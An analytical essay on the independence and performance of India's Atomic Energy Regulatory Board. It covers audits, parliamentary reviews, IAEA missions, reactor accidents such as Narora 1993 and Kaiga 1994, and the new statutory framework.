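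- **Own budget and staff.** The AERB worked out what it needed and submitted the figure to the DAE, which allocated the money under separate account heads. It depended on the DAE for administrative support too.
- **A superior without conflicting duties.** The AERB's chairman reported to that same person, whose department the AERB regulated.

The auditors concluded that the AERB had no effective independence by these criteria. The DAE replied that the board's chairman had the full powers of a head of department. It also said that a bill then before Parliament would make the regulator legally autonomous, but the bill never passed.

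The AERB disputed the finding on money. It told the Public Accounts Committee, which was reviewing the CAG's findings, that its budget went directly to the AEC for approval and not to the DAE. The difference matters little, because the AEC's chairman is also the DAE's Secretary. In 1997, an expert committee under Ramanna, who had signed the 1983 order, recommended giving the AERB's chairman the financial powers of a Secretary and full control of the board's funds. In 2012, the chairman was still subordinate to the DAE's Secretary in financial matters.

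The second criterion is less clear-cut than the auditors suggested. They reported no case of the government dismissing a chairman early, and the shortest term they list was the full three years. But even without any threat, a chairman who hopes for an extension has a reason to avoid annoying the people who recommend it.

### Powers that existed only on paper

The 1983 order gave the AERB the power to "frame rules and regulations" on safety. The Meckoni committee had suggested only that the board help the DAE frame them. In practice, the DAE followed the committee's version and kept making the rules itself under section 30 of the Act.

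The AERB could still issue safety codes and standards, and licensees were expected to comply with them under the radiation protection rules of 2004. But those standards drew their legal force partly from the rules, which the regulated department, the DAE, had written and could propose to change.

The board also had to wait for its enforcement powers. Under India's radiation rules, the government designates a "competent authority" to apply them. Under the 1983 order, the AERB was to have this authority's powers, but the government did not formally designate the board until December 1987. New rules came in 2004, and the government did not designate the board's chairman under them until October 2006. The CAG thought that nobody could have fixed accountability if a disaster had happened during these gaps. That may be too strong for the first gap, because the 1983 order had already granted the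 powers in general terms. But an operator in 1985 could still have challenged an AERB instruction on the ground that the government had not yet designated the board.

Fines were even less useful. The Act capped the fine for breaking a safety rule at 500 rupees, less than ten US dollars in 2012, unless another section set a heavier penalty. The AERB could not impose fines or set their size, because the DAE administered the penalties.

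When the Public Accounts Committee asked about this part of the CAG's report, the AERB's representatives said that nobody had ever used the fines, and that closing a plant for even a week costs its owner far more than any fine. They are probably right about power stations, and many regulators would rather have the power to stop a reactor than to fine its owner. But closing a plant is a drastic response to a late report or a missing record. The committee noted that in fifty years nobody had used the Act's prison terms either. That left the board with written warnings and restrictions on a facility's work, and no penalty between the two.

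### Licences, inspections and missing codes

The CAG found little wrong with the licensing of nuclear power plants. The AERB had followed the prescribed process, although it was slow to approve the sites of three plants, and twelve units had applied late to renew their licences. The auditors found far more to criticise at the hospitals, laboratories and factories that use radiation. These are the figures for some of the main types, from December 2011 and, for X-ray units, February 2012:

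| Type of facility | Number operating | Number with a valid licence or registration |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma irradiators | 17 | 17 |
| Research accelerators | 12 | 1 |
| Industrial radiography | 436 | 110 |
| Radiotherapy | 310 | 294 |
| CT scanners | 510 | 224 |
| Medical X-ray units | 57,443 | 5,270 |

About 91 per cent of the medical X-ray units were therefore unregistered. The DAE explained that the AERB had begun issuing formal licences only in 2006 and had given users other kinds of clearance before that. It also expected new staff to clear the backlog.

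The CAG's auditors found the same pattern in inspections. Under its manual, the AERB was to inspect each operating power plant every six months and each plant under construction every three months, and the auditors found that it did. The AERB had set no inspection frequency for radiation facilities, so the auditors used the lowest one suggested in an IAEA technical document. By that measure, the AERB had missed over 85 per cent of the inspections due at radiotherapy and industrial radiography units, both of which it classed as high-hazard, and over 97 per cent of those due at diagnostic X-ray facilities.

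The DAE blamed the rapid growth in the number of facilities and a lack of staff and infrastructure. It said inspections were increasing, which was true at least of radiotherapy, where inspectors visited 10 units in 2008–09 and 141 in 2011–12.

The AERB was also behind with its safety documents. It did not publish its first list of the codes, standards, guides and manuals it needed until 2001, eighteen years after its creation. By February 2012 it had issued 141 of the 168 documents on the revised list. It had finished all nine codes and standards for nuclear facilities, and about half of the 27 missing documents concerned radiation facilities. Of the 25 documents whose development times the auditors checked, only six were ready within four years, and three took between eight and twelve. The DAE replied that the subjects were complex and that experts sometimes disagreed. It accepted the auditors'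 criticism that the board had never written the general radiation safety policy the 1983 order called for, and promised to assemble one from existing documents.

Some defenders of the AERB thought these figures misleading. *CAG Appraisal of AERB Some Misplaced Concerns* (2012), from the Centre for Air Power Studies, a think tank in New Delhi, agreed that regulation needed streamlining but objected to judging the AERB purely by "counting and accounting". The blog ksparth (2012), apparently by the AERB's former secretary K.S. Parthasarathy, used the same phrase. It said the AERB had collected safety data on more than 30,000 X-ray units and directly suggested improvements, whereas it could have just issued each unit a number if registration were only paperwork. It also criticized the auditors for taking their inspection frequencies from the lowest grade of IAEA document when they could have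 used a code of conduct approved by the IAEA's board.

The point about X-ray units is fair, because a unit that the board had surveyed and advised was not entirely outside its oversight. The objection about inspections is less persuasive, since the auditors needed an outside benchmark only because the AERB had not set one. Neither criticism affects the findings on the board's legal position.

The figures also don't fit well with the idea that subordination weakened the AERB. If serving under the DAE's head had made the board lax, it should have fallen short at the DAE's own reactors. Instead it kept to its schedule there and fell far behind at hospitals and private firms, to which it was not subordinate. A shortage of staff explains this better. The AERB told the Public Accounts Committee that about 300 engineers and scientists could not possibly regulate more than 57,000 X-ray units. Subordination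 may have contributed indirectly, since a nuclear department has no strong reason to pay for inspectors of dental clinics, but the auditors did not show this.

Visits and licences are also the easiest parts of regulation to count, and the audit's evidence on how the power stations responded is less flattering. Between 2005 and 2012 the AERB carried out 166 inspections of operating power plants and research reactors. According to the CAG, the operators replied late to 75 of the resulting reports and did not reply to 25. Since 1987 SARCOP had made 3,200 recommendations to the plants it oversaw, and 375 were still outstanding, including 137 from before 2005. The AERB answered that these were mainly safety improvements and confidence-building measures that needed time, and that the number outstanding did not show how safe a plant was. That is hard to judge without knowing what the recommendations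 were, but the AERB had set no deadlines for them.

The power stations' operators also monitored their own workers' radiation doses, and the CAG found that the AERB had no direct role in independently checking them. Dose monitoring may even have been more independent in the 1960s, when each plant's health physicists did not answer to its manager on technical matters.

In its conclusion, the CAG wrote that the AERB was "on a very tenuous ground" by the standards of an independent regulator. It repeated in the same chapter that the AERB had followed the prescribed norms when licensing and inspecting nuclear power plants. Both statements can be true, because a regulator may carry out all its routine duties without needing to defy its superior.

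### What Parliament did with the audit

The Public Accounts Committee questioned the DAE and the AERB about the CAG's findings on 26 October 2012. The AERB's representatives said the board had all the legal status and independence it needed, and that being a creation of the executive had never hindered it. They cited occasions when it had ordered plants to shut down. The DAE's Secretary, however, told the committee that even the reforms proposed in 1997 had not been meant to make the board completely independent.

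The Public Accounts Committee sided with the CAG's auditors. In December 2013 it recommended that the government urgently make the regulator independent and comparable with those of other countries, and it gave the DAE six months to report what it had done. The DAE sent its eighteen replies more than four years after that deadline. In February 2020 a later Public Accounts Committee rejected seven of them, including those on statutory status, on the power to make rules and on fines. On all three, the DAE had answered that a new bill would deal with the matter.

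The AERB had made more progress on X-ray units. It had introduced online licensing, opened regional offices and issued licences or registrations for more than 23,500 X-ray machines. From April 2015 it had also carried out surprise inspections in over a dozen cities and sealed the equipment at 68 facilities. The committee welcomed this progress but wanted more. The AERB had done all this without any change in its legal position. More staff and better software could reduce the backlog at hospitals, but the board could not change whom it reported to, and those who could had still not completed that change almost forty years after the Meckoni report.

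### Six tests of the 1983 board

The CAG's four criteria do not cover who decides appeals or which facilities the regulator may inspect, though both can be just as important. A regulator with secure terms and its own money may still lose every serious dispute if the other side can appeal to a friendly body. It may also be wholly independent but have no authority over the most dangerous facilities. The table therefore adds a test for each of these two matters and applies all six tests to the board as the order of November 1983 created it.

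| Test | Position under the 1983 order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | The board set standards and reviewed new plants, but the DAE-SRC enforced the standards at running plants until the 1987 review, and one person headed both the DAE and the AEC | Partly passed |
| Secure terms | The order set no length of term and gave members no protection from removal | Failed |
| Own budget and staff | The chairman had a head of department's financial powers, but the DAE handled the budget, accounts and staffing | Mostly failed |
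| A superior without conflicting duties | The board answered to the AEC, whose chairman ran the DAE | Failed |
| Who decides appeals | The AEC decided them, and its decision was final | Failed |
| Which facilities the regulator may inspect | The remit covered installations inside and outside the DAE, including BARC, which the government later removed | Passed on paper |

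## How the regulator behaved and what accidents show

A regulator is independent in practice if it turns down, delays or penalises the organisations it regulates when safety requires it. The 1983 order plainly made the AERB a subordinate body, but its formal position does not show whether the nuclear programme had also captured it. That depends on what its chairmen and committees did when a safety problem was going to delay the programme or raise its costs.

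Subordination and capture need different remedies. Parliament can end subordination by giving the regulator a new superior, but the regulator would still be captured if its staff came from the industry, relied on the industry's laboratories and thought of the industry's engineers as colleagues.

Capture is harder to prove than independence because a regulator often leaves no record when it lets a problem wait, unlike when it orders a reactor shut. Much of the evidence on the AERB therefore comes from former insiders, who disagree with each other, and from accident investigations, which could establish who had known what.

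### Gopalakrishnan's list

The charge of regulatory capture came from A. Gopalakrishnan, the board's third chairman, who served from June 1993 to 16 June 1996. He had a doctorate from Berkeley and had worked in the United States for fifteen years. The AERB's *Obituary Dr. A. Gopalakrishnan* (2022) credits him with helping to make the board "a coming-of-age regulatory body".

In 1995 Gopalakrishnan and his staff reviewed the old recommendations of the safety committees of the DAE, NPCIL and the AERB, and collected those that nobody had fully carried out. The news magazine Outlook reported in mid-1996 that the review took nine months and 10,000 hours and drew on 700 internal references. The resulting secret report covered 134 safety issues. Some concerned emergency core cooling systems, which supply water to a reactor that has lost its normal coolant. *Threat Of A Serious Nuclear Accident Is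 Real*, Outlook's 1999 interview with Gopalakrishnan, dates the report to July 1995. The magazine's earlier article gives November, which may be when he submitted it to the AEC.

Some of these problems had gone unfixed for sixteen years. In another interview, India Environment Portal's *We are confusing national pride with nuclear safety* (1999), Gopalakrishnan said he had found the programme still not following recommendations from 1979 and 1987. The 1979 recommendations came from the review that the DAE had promptly begun after Three Mile Island. He thought the operators were putting off repairs that would have shut some reactors for nine months or a year. If he was right, in-house reviewers had found the faults but could not get them repaired, and the AERB had done little better in its first twelve years.

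Gopalakrishnan went public as he left office, blaming the backlog on "an accommodating and captive regulatory agency" and calling the AERB a subordinate organisation of the DAE. R. Chidambaram, then chairman of the AEC, replied that India had a very high standard of safety and that NPCIL and BARC had answered the report comprehensively. Unnamed people in the nuclear establishment attributed the affair to "personal differences".

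When Gopalakrishnan repeated his case in the magazine Frontline in March 1999, M. Das, NPCIL's chief engineer for safety and public awareness, accused him of scaremongering about a vital national programme. Frontline published Das's letter with Gopalakrishnan's answer as *An alarmist view on nuclear safety* (1999). Das wrote that the AERB normally told station directors about any lapse and they dealt with it immediately, but that Gopalakrishnan had abandoned this practice just before his term ended by sending a list to the AEC. He added that the AERB, NPCIL and the DAE belonged to "a single scientific fraternity" and were not adversaries.

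Das meant this as reassurance, but he described conditions in which a regulator can become captured without anyone intending it. Gopalakrishnan answered that the AERB reported to the AEC and was entitled to send it a list, and that the entire board had approved sending it.

The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests, because NPCIL never denied that the issues existed and accepted that 95 of them concerned its own operations. In mid-1996 its managing director said that it had dealt with 55, was working on 30 and would apply the other ten to reactors under construction. By May 1999, Das said, 78 were complete. Around the same time, the DAE said that 44 of all 134 issues remained. If these two counts are comparable, 27 of the 39 issues outside NPCIL were still open, at places such as BARC, the uranium mines and the fuel factories. The power stations, which attracted most of the criticism,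 had done much better than the rest of the programme.

The report was secret, so outsiders could not tell which of the 134 issues in the backlog might have caused an accident and which called only for minor improvements. A chairman of the AERB could evidently compile a list that embarrassed the DAE, get his board to approve it and put it before the government's most senior officials, but he could not make them act on it. Gopalakrishnan said he had discussed the list with the Cabinet Secretary, the Finance Secretary and the prime minister's secretary, all members of the AEC. He suspected that the prime minister's office did not want to upset scientists who were also building the bomb.

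### Orders that nobody appealed

Later leaders of the AERB rejected his account. In *AERB is independent, not DAE's extended arm* (Jog, 2013), S. S. Bajaj, then the board's chairman, said that reporting to the AEC meant in practice submitting an annual report and getting the annual budget approved. He said the arrangement had never hampered the board, which had taken many enforcement actions and, in extreme cases, shut plants down.

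A former secretary of the AERB wrote in the Deccan Herald in about 2011 that the board's annual reports listed more than 50 regulatory actions against DAE installations, including orders to run reactors at lower power or to shut them for tests. Some of these orders were very expensive. NPCIL could have appealed to the AEC, but it complied every time.

This counts against the idea that the AERB simply did what the programme wanted, since a wholly captured board would not have ordered expensive shutdowns. But 50 actions in about 27 years is roughly two a year across all the DAE's installations, and nobody has counted the occasions when the board should have acted and did not. Gopalakrishnan claimed there were many, and said the AERB had toned down its safety concerns and agreed to postpone essential repairs to suit the DAE's schedule.

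He also complained in 1999 that the DAE had not carried out the emergency cooling and containment tests that the AERB had required before four new reactors at Kaiga and in Rajasthan could start. But NPCIL was still finishing those reactors in May 1999, so it still had time to do the tests.

There may also have been no appeals because the operator, NPCIL, had already agreed to the decisions. When foreign regulators examined the AERB in 2015, they found that NPCIL was a full member of SARCOP, the committee that makes most decisions about operating reactors, and that the committee usually decided by consensus.

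### Borrowed expertise

Those foreign regulators came at India's invitation. From 16 to 27 March 2015, eleven senior regulators from nine countries worked with IAEA staff to compare the AERB's regulation of nuclear power plants with IAEA safety standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to India* (2015) is the most thorough outside assessment of how the board worked.

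The team wrote that it "did not notice instances" in which anyone had compromised the AERB's independence in practice. The government told Parliament, in an answer held in the Parliament Digital Library, that the mission had acknowledged the board's functional independence. The finding deserves some weight because the reviewers were regulators and knew what to look for. But they had less than two weeks and would have had difficulty discovering something like a telephone call from years before. They also relied partly on assurances from the chairman of the AEC and the head of NPCIL, who both told them that the AERB made its own decisions.

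They were more critical of the AERB's formal position and its working methods. Both the industry and the regulator answered to the AEC, which they thought could compromise the board's independence, so they recommended establishing the AERB in law as a separate body. They also found that its dealings with the operators needed "reinforcement", for reasons that a new law would not remove:

- NPCIL's representatives took part in committee decisions, when they should only have supplied information.
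- The AERB carried out few planned inspections on site and depended heavily on monthly committee meetings.
- When a station did quality checks on equipment that holds in the reactor's pressure, the AERB looked at the paperwork afterwards and did not inspect the work as it happened.
- In an emergency, the AERB would rely on information sent from the site and would not check conditions there itself.

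Much of this stemmed from a shortage of people who understood reactors and did not work for the programme. BARC was the AERB's most important technical adviser, and it also advised NPCIL. An agreement between BARC and the AERB barred any expert from supporting both sides at once, but the IAEA team thought this depended heavily on the integrity of managers in both organisations. The AERB replied that BARC's distance from its decisions left BARC free to challenge them when new evidence appeared. That is an advantage, although BARC was also a "named member" of the board's safety committees.

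The committees had been even closer to the programme in the 1990s. Gopalakrishnan said that DAE engineers made up more than 95 per cent of the members of the AERB's safety evaluation committees, and that the department's top management often instructed them on crucial issues. Anil Kakodkar, who later chaired the AEC, had sat on the AERB's safety review committee for operating plants, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Gopalakrishnan writes in *Sham safety regulation, ill-thought expansion plans* that nearly every AERB chairman after him had already had a long career in the DAE or NPCIL.

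The former AERB secretary pointed out that no nuclear regulator has all its expertise in-house. The AERB then had about 200 scientists and engineers who could judge for themselves what BARC told them, and over 50 of them had more than fifteen years' experience. The AERB had also opened its own safety research institute at Kalpakkam in 1999.

It is hard to find competent inspectors who have never worked with the people they inspect. The AERB recruited mainly through the DAE's training schools and sent new staff to power stations, sometimes for two or three years, where some qualified as reactor control engineers. The IAEA team praised this training as good practice. It also listed the hiring of experts from the power stations among the AERB's potential conflicts of interest, because the board had no formal cooling-off rule. Both judgements are reasonable, because inspectors who spend years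 at a power station learn how a reactor works but also make friends with its operators.

Funding also affected expertise. In its plan for 2012–17, the AERB asked the government, through the AEC, for 134 more staff. By March 2015 the AEC had asked for more details, but there was still no decision. The AERB was still filling the 130 posts it had been granted under the previous plan. It told the reviewers that such delays were normal in government budgeting, which is probably true. But the division that regulated 20 operating reactors had only about 50 people.

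The DAE did not always wait for the AERB's approval before it started building. It sought approval for a reprocessing plant at Kalpakkam in 1994, after construction had begun. A regulator can still demand changes at that stage, but they cost far more than changes to a drawing, and a refusal would mean abandoning a partly built plant.

A smaller team returned in June 2022. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to India* (2022) closed 11 of the 13 recommendations from 2015. By then, the AERB had set up a separate inspection directorate and inspected power stations more often, and the government had given it more resources. By 2025 the AERB had resident observers at four power station sites.

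But the team kept the recommendation on legal independence open, and it could not confirm how far the AEC's power to hear appeals extended into the AERB's safety decisions. Some of the recommendations it closed were also not quite finished. It closed the one on the AERB's dealings with operators partly because the AERB and BARC were still applying their conflict-of-interest agreement, which already existed when the earlier team worried about it in 2015, and partly because a procedure required outside committee members to declare that they had no conflict of interest. It is unclear how an NPCIL employee could honestly sign such a declaration before a decision about an NPCIL reactor.

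### Narora, 1993

The most serious accident at an Indian power reactor happened early on 31 March 1993 at Narora, in Uttar Pradesh. Ramana and Kumar (2010), in *Safety First?*, reconstruct it from official documents, press reports and technical studies. Two turbine blades in the first unit broke off from metal fatigue and sliced through others. The unbalanced turbine shook so violently that it broke pipes carrying hydrogen coolant. The hydrogen caught fire, and leaking oil spread the fire through the turbine building. The flames reached four sets of power cables, and the whole unit lost electricity.

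The operators shut the reactor down by hand 39 seconds into the accident. About ten minutes later smoke drove them out of the control room, and they could not return for nearly thirteen hours. Their unit's panel in the emergency control room had no power, so they could not tell what state the reactor was in. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, and its fuel can melt without cooling, so the operators used diesel fire pumps to circulate cooling water. Some climbed the building with battery lamps and opened valves by hand to release boron, which would keep the chain reaction from restarting. Almost four hours in, the two working pumps stopped for reasons nobody has identified. A third was out of service for maintenance. Power returned after 17 hours.

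No large release of radioactivity followed. Chidambaram said later that year that the reactor had "worked perfectly according to design". Das denied that it had come close to a meltdown, while Gopalakrishnan said the fire could have caused a partial one. The successful shutdown supports Das, but the operators had to improvise the cooling with fire pumps that then failed, which the designers surely did not intend.

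NPCIL had received a warning about the blades. GEC, which designed the turbine, had seen similar blades crack elsewhere and in 1989 sent a corrected design to Bharat Heavy Electricals, the Indian manufacturer. The manufacturer urged NPCIL to replace the blades, but NPCIL did so only after the fire. Das said that GEC had recommended a first inspection after 20,000 hours of operation, and that the blades broke after only 16,000 because the frequency of the northern electricity grid, which NPCIL could not control, varied so much. Gopalakrishnan replied that GEC's figure assumed turbines with little vibration. He said that Narora's vibrated a great deal and that the DAE had trusted the figure without asking whether it suited Indian conditions. Gopalakrishnan has the better argument, because Ramana and Kumar list shutdowns for turbine vibration at other Indian reactors throughout the 1980s, and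 two broken blades at a Rajasthan reactor in 1983.

The cable layout was a separate mistake. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, American regulators required reactors to keep backup cables apart so that one fire could not destroy them all. Other countries took similar measures. In 1985, a cable fire disabled four pumps at a reactor in Rajasthan. Narora still started up in 1989 with the cables for its four backup power supplies in the same duct and no fire-resistant barrier between them.

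The AERB must share responsibility for the cables. Narora started up after the 1983 order, which required the board to review a new plant's final design, so the board either missed the cable layout or accepted it. For the blades, however, the accounts describe the manufacturer warning NPCIL and do not mention anyone telling the AERB. A more independent regulator that never received the warning might have reacted the same way.

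After the accident the board was firm. Its specialists required NPCIL to modify the blades, and it ordered each heavy-water unit in the country to shut down in turn to have its turbine and generator inspected. NPCIL obeyed, but Ramana and Kumar found that blades failed again at Narora's second unit in 1995.

### Kaiga, 1994

On 13 May 1994, part of the inner containment dome of a reactor under construction at Kaiga, in Karnataka, collapsed. About 130 tonnes of concrete fell from nearly 30 metres. A containment dome is supposed to keep radioactive material inside if all other safeguards fail, but this reactor had no fuel yet. According to the official count, 14 workers had minor injuries, which critics found hard to believe because hundreds were employed on the site.

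Gopalakrishnan blamed the design. He said NPCIL's senior civil engineers, who were on close terms with the private firms that drew up the plans, passed the drawings on without checking them properly. The AERB did not catch the errors because it had almost no civil engineers. DAE officials admitted that they had tested the cement and steel but not the finished concrete.

If the board had no one who could read the drawings, it would have missed the errors no matter whom it reported to. Subordination may have contributed, because the AERB got its money through the DAE, the department it regulated, but no one has shown that the DAE refused a request for civil engineers.

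The AERB's subordination did matter after the collapse. Gopalakrishnan appointed an independent committee to investigate, and he said the AEC chairman asked him to withdraw it and leave the matter to NPCIL's own inquiry. The DAE then complained to a minister in the prime minister's office, who tried to make him back down, but he refused. When the two reports reached the AEC, its members from outside the DAE rejected NPCIL's report, which Gopalakrishnan called a cover-up, and the AEC approved the AERB's.

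This is the clearest known test of the board's independence, although most of the details come from one participant. The DAE's head tried to stop an inquiry and failed, partly because other AEC members were willing to disagree with him. But the public did not see the inquiry's findings. When Outlook reminded Gopalakrishnan in the interview *Set AERB Free* that he had promised to release the report, he said the AEC's chairman had told him orally not to publish it.

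NPCIL redesigned the dome and used stronger concrete, under a review that, according to Das, had satisfied the AERB. The work delayed reactors at Kaiga and in Rajasthan by three years.

### Kalpakkam, 2003, and Mayapuri, 2010

The Kalpakkam reprocessing plant had been running for about five years when, on 21 January 2003, workers went to collect a sample of low-level waste. A valve had failed and let highly radioactive waste into the area. The area had no radiation monitors and no device to detect such a failure, so the workers learned of the danger only after they had processed the sample. Six of them received high doses.

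The plant belonged to BARC, whose facilities the government had removed from the AERB's remit in 2000, so BARC was again reviewing its own safety. A safety committee recommended shutting the plant, but BARC's management kept it running. The employees' union wrote to the director with ten demands, including a full-time safety officer, and got no answer. Some months later the union went on strike. The management transferred some of the organisers, threatened others, and had everyone back at work within two days. The union then told the press. Managers acknowledged the worst radiation exposure in the history of the Indian programme only after the union did so, and they attributed it to the workers' "over enthusiasm and error of judgment".

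In 1985 BARC followed its reviewers' advice to stop the Dhruva reactor when damaged fuel was contaminating it, but in 2003 it ignored similar advice about a plant that it wanted to keep running. M.S.R. Sarma's claim that nobody in power had overruled the safety body in his time may be true, but it was no longer true of BARC by 2003.

The fourth case happened outside the DAE's own plants. In April 2010, scrap workers in Mayapuri, in west Delhi, took apart an old irradiator that the University of Delhi had sold at auction. It contained cobalt-60, a strong source of gamma radiation. Several people fell ill, and one of them died.

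The AERB was responsible for regulating sources like this one and had evidently lost track of it. The university was not the board's superior and had no power over its budget, so subordination can hardly explain the failure. A much better explanation is the board's thin coverage of hospitals, laboratories and factories, which the national auditor criticised two years later. In 2022 the IAEA's team was still recommending a national policy on who must recover "orphan" sources, which are no longer under anyone's control. The university accident was the only one of the four in which radiation killed someone, and it was also the furthest from the DAE.

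### What the safety record can show

No Indian power reactor has had a large release of radioactivity. The programme's defenders emphasise this, and the day-to-day record is also good. The AERB's *Significant Events* (2026) rates the events that power stations report on an international scale from 0, for no safety significance, to 7, for a disaster like Chernobyl. In 2025 the stations reported 34 significant events, of which the AERB rated 32 at 0. The other two were ordinary industrial accidents. Nine more events followed in the first three months of 2026, including one at Kaiga rated 1.

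These numbers have long been steady. In 2015, the IAEA's reviewers reported 30 to 40 significant events a year, out of 400 to 500 reports of all kinds. Dataful, an Indian data portal, counts 650 from 2004 to 2023, or about 32 a year. A steady flow of minor reports is mildly encouraging, because operators who hide problems usually report fewer of them.

Large nuclear accidents are so rare everywhere that their absence in India proves little. If something has not happened in a given number of reactor-years, a common rule of thumb is to divide three by that number to get the highest rate that the record cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence. In 2007 the Indian government called its safety record excellent after 260 reactor-years, which gives a limit of one large release every 87 reactor-years. India has probably passed 600 reactor-years by now, which lowers the limit to one every 200 reactor-years.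 With 24 reactors, that would still allow a large release about every eight years. The true rate is almost certainly much lower, but engineers have to study the reactors themselves to show that.

Ramana and Kumar make a similar argument without the arithmetic. They think it is more useful to study small failures that could have become large ones, and they find that the same kinds recur. In March 1999 a plug slipped out of a coolant channel at the Madras station while staff were testing an inspection device, and 14 tonnes of radioactive heavy water spilled. The AERB reviewed the device and suggested changes to its design and operation and to training. In 2003 another six tonnes leaked at Narora while the same kind of device was in use. Either NPCIL had carried out the board's advice badly or the advice was not enough.

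Ramana and Kumar conclude that the DAE does not yet have the capacity to run its plants safely. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because turbines vibrate and pipes leak at power stations in every country, and they do not compare India's rate of such faults with any other country's. Their examples are more persuasive as evidence that the DAE is slow to learn from particular faults, as with the turbine blades. Mohan, writing for an Indian think tank after the 2015 review, was less critical, arguing that the safety structures had served the country well but needed an upgrade.

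India has never had an independent regulator, so nobody can settle the matter by comparing its record with and without one. Comparing the years before and after 1983 does not help much, since the reactors, the operators' experience and the rules for reporting accidents all changed too. A more promising comparison would be between NPCIL's reactors, which the AERB inspects, and BARC's plants, which it has not inspected since 2000. But BARC does not publish the figures needed for this.

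Control over records also limits what anyone can say about workers' health. Power stations send their radiation dose figures directly to the national registry at BARC, although the AERB can consult them. The system does catch some problems, as in November 2009, when routine urine tests at Kaiga found that workers had taken in tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The AERB announced that two of them would slightly exceed the annual limit of 30 millisieverts. After the 1999 spill at Madras, by contrast, it was union representatives who told the press that seven of the 42 workers who mopped up could no longer work in radioactive areas. Ramana had calculated that the clean-up gave each worker 6 to 8 millisieverts an hour, enough to pass the annual limit in about five hours.

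Least is known about temporary workers, whom the stations often hired for cleaning. The DAE says it sets a lower dose limit for them than for permanent staff. As chairman of the AERB, Gopalakrishnan asked the Rajasthan station how many villagers had worked in its radioactive areas in the 1970s and 1980s, and for how long. He never received an answer, and he said the station had no database it could use to give one.

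## Regulation by statute and the facilities left outside it

Which facilities a regulator may inspect and shut matters as much as its rank, since even a fully independent board cannot protect workers at a plant its inspectors may not enter. The 1983 order gave the AERB a low rank but authority over every installation inside and outside the DAE. In 2000 the DAE took back an important part of that authority. The law of December 2025 raises the board's rank somewhat but lets the DAE keep the authority it took back.

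### The order of 25 April 2000

On 25 April 2000 R. Chidambaram, then Secretary of the DAE, issued an office memorandum transferring the AERB's regulatory and safety functions at BARC to an "Internal Safety Committee Structure", which BARC's own director would set up. BARC's facilities included the CIRUS and Dhruva research reactors and the Kalpakkam reprocessing plant where six workers received high radiation doses in 2003.

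Three months later a member of Parliament asked whether the government meant to keep the nuclear weapons programme out of the AERB's jurisdiction, and why. The minister replied that the change would ensure safety in "strategic activities" and that other nuclear weapon states had similar arrangements (Lok Sabha, *Atomic Energy Regulatory Board*, 2000). The minister added that BARC would still follow the principles in the AERB's safety codes and keep to its limits on the public's exposure to radiation. The reply did not mention limits on workers' exposure.

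Secrecy was a real concern two years after the 1998 tests. An inspector at a reprocessing plant could learn how much plutonium it handles, and a foreign government could estimate from that how many bombs India has. But the government could have vetted a small group of AERB inspectors for this work. The minister said the AERB had been regulating BARC until then, and did not claim that this had caused a leak or any other problem. His answer also covered the whole laboratory, although the question was about weapons. The comparison with other weapon states was only partly right. The US Department of Energy oversees safety at its own weapons plants, but since the late 1980s a separate board created by Congress has also examined them and published recommendations.

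In *Undermining Nuclear Safety*, Gopalakrishnan (2000) objected that the people who managed BARC's installations would now be responsible for regulating them. He had spent years attacking the AERB's subordination to the DAE, but it was consistent for him to want the AERB to keep regulating BARC. The AERB's chairman and BARC's director both answered to Chidambaram, so the same person was at the top before and after the memorandum. The AERB was a weak regulator, but its inspectors had not worked for BARC's director, whereas the new in-house review committees did.

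The episode also showed that an executive order gives a regulator little protection. The government had issued the 1983 order in the president's name, and it clearly covered BARC, but the head of the regulated department was able to bypass it with just a memorandum.

### Attempts at a law, 1992 to 2014

A statute can protect a regulator in ways that an order cannot. Only Parliament can repeal a statute. A statute can also fix the chairman's term and the grounds for dismissal, give the regulator its own power to make binding rules, and send disputes to a court. But Parliament has to choose to include these protections, and it could instead pass a statute that puts the regulator under the department it regulates.

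India took a long time to pass a statute. The Meckoni committee made a proposal in 1981, and the government returned to the subject in 1992. Ramanna's expert committee considered the board's powers again in 1997, and in 2007 the government withdrew a proposal to change the law.

The most serious attempt followed the Fukushima accident in March 2011. That September, the Indian government introduced the Nuclear Safety Regulatory Authority Bill, which would have replaced the AERB with a statutory authority. A Council of Nuclear Safety, chaired by the prime minister, would have overseen safety policy and set up the committees that chose the authority's members.

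Critics, including Gopalakrishnan, thought the new body would still be too weak. The government could have given it directions and even superseded it. The government could also have exempted facilities on grounds of national security and created separate regulators for them, so the bill would have put the principle of the 2000 memorandum into law. Even so, the bill would have taken the choice of regulators away from the head of the DAE, which the 2025 Act does not do. The bill lapsed in May 2014, when the president dissolved the Lok Sabha after the general election.

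### Two permissions for one reactor

Like the 1948 Act, the SHANTI Act combines promotion and regulation. Its full title begins with the "promotion and development" of nuclear energy, followed by a regulatory framework for its safe use. The most important provision for the regulator's independence is section 2(6), which, as printed in the Gazette of India, defines "Central Government" as the Department of Atomic Energy. The phrase had long meant this in practice under the 1962 Act. The new Act makes it the legal definition, so every power it gives to the Central Government belongs to the DAE.

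Anyone who wants to build or run a reactor will need a licence from the DAE and a safety authorisation from the board. The DAE considers the applicant's finances, management, technical ability and security arrangements before granting a licence. The board's own regulations specify which licensed activities need an authorisation. Either body may refuse an application but must record its reasons.

This division is sensible in some respects. Radiation specialists have no special skill in judging whether a company is solvent or has hostile owners. If the board refuses an authorisation, the DAE cannot get the reactor running by granting a licence. The double permission is not entirely new. In 2025, under the old law, the DAE permitted the company ASHVINI to build and run a nuclear plant in Rajasthan, while the AERB dealt with the consent for its site.

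The board also gets stronger enforcement powers. It can suspend or cancel an authorisation after a hearing, search premises, seal equipment and order a business to stop work temporarily. The Act is unclear about whether the board can also suspend or cancel a licence. Sections 8 and 31 appear to allow this, but section 24 lets the board only recommend it to the DAE. The difference should rarely matter, because a plant cannot lawfully run without a safety authorisation.

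Fines now range from 50,000 rupees for a minor breach to 10 million rupees (a little over 100,000 US dollars) for a severe one, up from a maximum of 500 rupees. The board can appoint one of its own officers to impose them, whereas the DAE administered the penalties under the 1962 Act. These fines fill much of the gap between a written warning and a shutdown for hospitals and small firms, but they would do little to deter the owner of a power station. A 700-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at four rupees a kilowatt-hour earns enough to pay the maximum fine in less than four hours. Serious or repeated breaches are crimes punishable by up to five years in prison. If a government department commits one, the new Act presumes that its head is guilty, so on paper the board could authorise a prosecution of the Secretary of the DAE.

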